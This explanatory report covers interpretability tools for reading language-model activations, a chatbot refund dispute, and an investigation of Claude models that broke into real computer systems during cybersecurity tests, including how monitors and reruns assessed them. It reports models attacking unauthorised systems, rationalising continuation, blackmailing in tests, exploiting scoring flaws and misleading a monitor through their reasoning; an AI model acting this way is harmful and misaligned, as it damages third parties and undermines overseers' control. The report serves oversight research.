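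The calculation in step 3 is exact for the imitation, which may not work the way the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features without any corrections, the outputs matched the original model's only about half the time. The error nodes correct the totals on a given prompt, but they have no interpretation, so a graph that relies heavily on them leaves much of the computation unexplained. Step 5 connects the graph to the real model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), therefore treats its graphs as hypotheses. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

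One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could complete this using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both routes. To test the two-step route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model output "Sacramento".

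*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes a similar test. Given "the opposite of small is", the model normally answers "large". When the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", it answered "little".

In the other case, a model added 36 and 59 by one method and explained its answer by another. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, suggests that this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. An observer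 with only the text could not have detected the mismatch, since the method the model described also gives 95.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary, even for short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result. Each graph also explains just one prompt, so the Dallas graph can't show whether the model takes the same two steps for Toronto, or for Dallas in a differently worded question.

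### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried to shorten those hours of interpretation by having a language model describe activations in ordinary sentences. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, the difficulty is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got around this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns one token's activations at a chosen layer into a few short paragraphs. The second reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first copy when the second succeeds. The measure of success is:

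share explained = 1 − (squared error of the rebuilt activations / squared error of always guessing the average)

The models start by imitating text summaries that another Claude model wrote, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Because the two copies were trained together, their descriptions could have carried information in a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

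They also used the descriptions to intervene. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and had the second copy turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between these activations to the model's own. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time and some of the results were garbled.

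Anthropic used the tool in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An ordinary trace would contain both numbers but no explanation of why the model answered 491. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the rigged tool and later used that result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" outweighing those for the rigged tool's "ends in 92".

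The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence would also fit an earlier decision to deceive that the descriptions did not show until the answer.

The main weakness is that the descriptions can include invented details. Descriptions of the couplet quoted made-up lines, and a description of a text on Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether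 any single claim was true.

These rules come from claims about the input text, because people can check those. Auditors mostly want to know about other claims, such as "the model suspects a test", and nobody has shown that the rules hold for those. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this case indirectly by varying how realistic the tests were. When the prompts looked more like real use, suspicion appeared in the descriptions less often, or no more often. It appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned suspicion in its own output.

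On a blackmail test, however, the tool found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and most samples missed the relevant passage. Running the tool on every token would take a lot of compute, because it generates about 500 tokens for each description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens, and many agent runs are that long.

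### The Jacobian lens

A cheaper method produces lists of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the last layer would change after a tiny change to each number in an earlier one. They average these tables over 1,000 prompts, and over the current token and all later ones:

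J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of activations at a layer, norm rescales it, and W is the table that turns last-layer activations into token scores. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activations push the model to output it, now or later. An activation may make a word more likely for reasons specific to one prompt, and the averaging is meant to remove such effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, J would have about 16.8 million numbers per layer, which researchers need to compute only once.

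For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on 50 two-step questions, which partly answers the complaint about explanations based on a single prompt. Swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also considered whether the "spider" direction might simply contain a bit of "8". If so, swapping the answers directly should have worked at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier.

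Another of their experiments is relevant to every method evaluated by reconstruction. They split an ordinary probe's direction for an intermediate concept into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Share of 90 questions with the new answer |
|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 60% |
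| The part of the probe that lens directions reproduce | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the lens part held at its normal value | 6% |

A small part of the activations therefore largely determined the model's answers to these questions. A description that explains 70% of the variance, or even more, could still leave out the part that determined the answer.

The lens also misses computations that don't pass through such word-like directions. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one after a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named the language as French and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring.

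*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains outside reviews that Anthropic invited. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, a competitor. His team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives. He considers it clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them.

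The blackmail test shows why he makes that distinction. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails anyone in this scenario, and the lens shows words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model reads it. When the researchers suppressed those directions, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda points out a more mundane possible explanation. Suppressing the direction for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and not writing that the scenario is fictional may itself change how the model acts. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model didn't blackmail anyone even when it wrote nothing about a test.

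### Predictive concept decoders

Transluce's newer method, from Huang and colleagues, answers questions about a model's activations. An encoder reduces each token's activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, a modified copy of the same model, uses those concepts to answer a question such as "Is the assistant assuming a particular value of the user's gender?" The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't influence which concepts it selects.

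In training, the model reads a passage of ordinary web text, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle of the passage, and the decoder predicts the words that come next. Huang and colleagues then trained the decoder on questions about 78 user attributes, such as marital status, and tested it on gender and age. With enough web text, it did about as well as a decoder that read the full activations, though compression reduced accuracy on some harder tasks.

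The advantage is that a reader can trace an answer to a short list of concepts. When Llama refused a harmful request, its reply typically mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's answer mentioned legal liability, and concepts described as relating to liability were active. Huang and colleagues call such uses speculative. To show that liability influenced the refusal, researchers would have to suppress those concepts and check whether the model still refused.

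The descriptions can also be hard to use. In one example, the model had been told that the user was male, and the relevant concepts were "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". Someone who knows what the model was told can guess the connection, but someone who saw only the concepts might conclude that the conversation was about two men.

| Method | What the reader gets | How researchers check it | Where they have used it |
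|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | A few short paragraphs per token | Rebuilding the activations, editing the text to change behaviour | Audits of Claude models before release |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single tokens | Swapping or suppressing directions | Released Claude models, open-weight models |
| Predictive concept decoder | Answers to questions, with a list of concepts | Comparing answers with behaviour, inspecting the concepts | An open-weight Llama model |

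For the Claude models, these uses are limited to research and audits on selected transcripts, and don't extend to reading the activations behind every customer's conversation. The lens takes little enough compute that Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it at scale to flag transcripts for review.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler tools

An ordinary probe is often better than an SAE when the question is known in advance. In 2025, Nanda's team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than simple linear probes at recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar data, and the team scaled back its work on SAEs. The result isn't surprising, because an SAE discards part of the activations and its features aren't learned for the specific task.

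The argument for SAEs is that they can reveal something nobody thought to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems used to train chatbots, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly. SAEs did not reliably help, revealing a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find that idea without access to the training data.

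But the autoencoder gave no benefit when agents could search the documents from the first stage of the model's training. Those documents included the made-up study that had taught the model about the flaws, and agents found it almost immediately with a text search. A developer with good records of its training data may therefore need these tools less than an outside auditor does.

The Jacobian lens also worked well on this model, showing "reward" or "bias" even when the question was 17 times 23. Nanda was impressed but doubts how far the result generalises, since narrow training of this sort may leave a model representing the same subject all the time. The lens might show much less in a model that learned an unwanted behaviour during ordinary training.

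### Access to the weights

All these methods need white-box access. Transluce's tools, for example, can't work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o without the developers' cooperation, because the weights are private. Outsiders can study open-weight models instead, and Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform, offers the lens, natural language autoencoders and a circuit tracer. However, a finding about Qwen may not hold for Claude, and it doesn't explain a particular answer that Claude gave.

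Developers have access to their models' internals, but they also have a reason to want reassuring results. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, worries that if developers rewarded models for activations that look harmless when decoded, models might learn to make their activations look harmless. The decoded activations could then become less informative, as written reasoning can when models are trained on it.

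If the shop ran its agent on an open-weight model, its engineers could apply the lens at the point where the agent chose the wrong order. They might see "latest" or "parcel" among the top words and guess what the agent had matched on. They would be less likely to see the order number, because it usually spans several tokens and the standard lens shows only single tokens. To test their guess, they would have to swap or suppress the directions they had found, rerun the agent, and compare the results with those of random changes, both on this complaint and on many others.

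## Incidents, audits and legal record-keeping: what the records settled

Most people in a dispute with a company over its chatbot can't examine the model's activations, and they may not need to. In this section, "observability" means how well someone can answer a particular question about an incident from the records available to them. Deciding whether a company owes a customer money usually takes far less evidence than explaining why its chatbot gave a wrong answer.

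### A refund decided on a screenshot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

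The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) relies on very few records. Moffatt supplied a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada supplied a screenshot of part of a web page. The tribunal also had emails, including one in which an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The decision mentions no server log, system prompt or model version, and it doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model.

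Liability didn't depend on any of this. The tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, whether its statement was untrue or misleading, whether it had been negligent, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the site's ordinary pages.

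Internal records might have helped Air Canada defend itself against the negligence claim. If the airline had tested the chatbot's answers about bereavement fares, or had logs showing that the chatbot normally answered correctly, it could have argued that it had taken reasonable care. Instead, it argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site.

The airline also lost on other points because records were missing. It relied on contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It denied Moffatt's figures but gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the $380 per flight that Moffatt said an airline employee had quoted by telephone. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

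The screenshot was enough because Air Canada didn't dispute what the chatbot had written. Screenshots are easy to fake, and if Air Canada had called this one a forgery, the best evidence would have been the airline's own log of the conversation. The case leaves the cause of the error unknown. The chatbot may have used an outdated document, as the shop's agent did in the kettle run, or made the policy up. The tribunal could decide the claim without knowing which, but Air Canada would need to find out to fix the chatbot.

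### Finding the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

A model's beliefs and motives are much harder to establish. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to obtain a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

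| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Part of a replica of the internet, until near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company, but part of the exercise |
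| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another party's system after trying and failing to end the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed the first three incidents in July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, and one of them contained the fourth incident.

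Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million (about 2%) that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about those four, so finding them again doesn't show how many unknown incidents the search would miss.

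The transcripts are strong evidence of what the models did, because they contain the tool calls and results, but weaker evidence of the consequences. Anthropic notes that it is hard to tell from the internal model's transcript alone that the model caused any harm.

### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models seemed to have attacked real targets thinking they were simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the company sent Congress a letter blaming the misconfiguration and later walked it back.

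The evidence for this explanation was the models' written reasoning, which often leaves out what influenced an answer. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had meanwhile tested the explanation in several other ways, mostly on Mythos 5.

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was working on real systems. They showed each tool result from the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and ignored the question in the other 27%.

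The gap between 79% and 1% exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that the original model never had to answer. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, which spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether its internet was real and took a position on all but 7% of the evidence. The difference is still large: copies of that model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

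The researchers also interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the harmful software, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share rose from 13% to 27%.

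These answers suggest that the model's stated confidence depended on more than the evidence. But the model gave them after the incident, so they don't record what it was computing at the time, and they also changed with the wording of the questions.

### Rerunning the transcripts with changes

In the most informative tests, the researchers changed part of a transcript and ran the model again from that point. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, they added signs that the environment was real. The model's reasoning then acknowledged that the environment might be real in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%.

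This counts heavily against the July explanation. If the model had acted only because it was sure that nothing was real, raising doubts should have made it act less often. But its beliefs did matter. When the researchers added a line clearly stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Mythos 5 seems to have stopped only when it was nearly certain that the environment was real.

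Reminders had a similarly fragile effect. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system not named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

The internal research model's judgement looked worse in reruns than in the original transcript, which ends with the model recognising a real company and leaving it alone. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be about 43%. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

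Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It wrote that the company was real, and 89% of its answers to a direct question agreed. It attacked because it took the company to be part of the exercise. Adding further evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, but evidence that it had no permission did:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
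|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record for a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading information.

Reruns also have weaknesses. In longer reruns, another Claude model generated the tool results, which may have been unrealistic. The tested model also began each rerun with a history of misbehaviour in its context, which may have encouraged it to continue. Language models graded most of the outputs, and people checked only some of the grades. Grading errors matter less in comparisons between two conditions, because the same errors probably affect both.

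### What the activations added

Anthropic's researchers also examined activations to look for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it represented internally. They used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

In one case, the model's reasoning referred to a simulated payment page, while an autoencoder's description referred to a real one. Of 234 actions for which the model wrote that its environment was simulated, 44 (19%) had a description indicating that it was real. But these descriptions often include invented details, and without a comparable count from an environment that really was simulated, it's hard to tell how many of the 44 reflect a hidden doubt.

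With the template lens, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The difference is small, and a model may represent uncertainty without doubting that the environment is simulated.

The researchers also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm. In some descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could simply be an accurate summary of the text, since the model was arguing that it could continue.

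Anthropic concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or tried to conceal what they did. The transcripts and reruns support the finding of recklessness well. The evidence of bias is also good, though the size of the bias is uncertain. Anthropic calls the evidence from activations weak, so it is still unclear whether Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote.

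Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking seems wrong for this investigation, because both kinds of evidence depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly and accurately, which was in doubt. The reruns did the most to overturn the July explanation, and they didn't depend on such reports.

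Testing newer models in imitation scenarios is no substitute for records of real incidents. In one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. All three models did so only after describing some part of the situation as fake, which was correct because the scenario was a test.

### A monitor misled by reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor checks transcripts afterwards, mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless actions. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the full Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

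The internal research model had the opposite result. The monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. A developer could run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning, at roughly twice the cost. The 50% figure would be less impressive if the monitor also flagged half of all legitimate security work.

Another safeguard, part of Claude Code, judges each proposed action before it happens. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the run looked like an ordinary exercise and the safeguard's instructions allowed such exercises.

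### What METR could see

Anthropic chose which of these findings to publish, but it released the complete Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis of that incident. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

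METR had much less access for its October review of the company's risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted, includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in the report, up from "very low".

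Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

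The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report can't assess those examples. The reviewers could compare the two versions but couldn't check either against the underlying transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

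Anthropic had already published some evidence of weak monitoring in September, when it reported the 1% result for Mythos 5. It promised to make the monitor more robust and, in the meantime, began running another classifier on its internal use to look for similar incidents.

METR had a stronger basis for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

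*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public report described the speed-up of Anthropic's research as "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private report the company considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it hid how close the figure was to the threshold and how unsure the company was.

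METR's reviews now come with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose the removals and tell readers, who can't check the missing evidence, whether any findings depended heavily on it. An earlier assessment of four companies, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), has a similar statement.

Auditors working from a company's report also depend on the company to find and disclose its own gaps. The Next Web highlights Anthropic's admission in August that filters meant to block help with biological weapons hadn't run on 133 million chats with contractors. An outsider given only the filters' alerts might have taken the lack of alerts from those chats as a good sign.

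Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Even an auditor with every record would have to rely on judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on logs. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. A shop's refund agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

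| Law | Duty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the automatic logs they control | At least six months, in most cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Companies using the system keep the automatic logs they control | At least six months, in most cases |
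| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours |

The AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the current text before relying on the original date. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

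None of these laws specifically requires anyone to keep a model's written reasoning or its activations. Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies details, such as when each use began and ended, only for certain biometric systems. A company could probably meet the general requirement with a log of inputs, actions and outcomes. If its automatic logs included written reasoning, the retention rules would presumably cover that too.

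SB 53 is mainly about reporting. A report must give the date of the incident, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it briefly. A developer could do this without attaching a transcript. The law does require developers who redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years.

Its definition of a critical incident covers only certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic's four incidents seem to fall outside this definition, because they were intrusions into computer systems and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

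### Who holds which record

The people who most need an explanation often hold the fewest records:

| Who | What they usually hold | What they can verify | What they can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own messages, the replies, any screenshots | What the company told them | Why the system gave that answer |
| Company using the model | Its traces, system prompt, documents and payment records | What its application did, and whether its documents were correct | How a closed model reached its output |
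| Model provider | The weights, the full reasoning and any conversations it keeps | What the model received and produced, and how changes affect it | What happened in a customer's own systems |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the agreement allows, from a single report to transcripts and interviews | Whether public claims match the private evidence | Whether that evidence is complete |

A company that runs an open-weight model itself combines two of these positions. Other companies may have less data than the table shows, because tracing software often omits message text by default. The provider may delete its copies before anyone notices a problem. If both happen, a customer's screenshot could be the only surviving record of the conversation.

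An outside tester that runs its own tests depends less on the developer. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the institute ran the test, it could find and report the incident without waiting for Anthropic to search its transcripts.

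The organisations that Claude models broke into may also hold useful records. Their server logs can show what someone accessed or deleted, and when. Investigators could compare those logs with Anthropic's transcripts, which could show that a transcript is missing, though the logs wouldn't show what the model believed.
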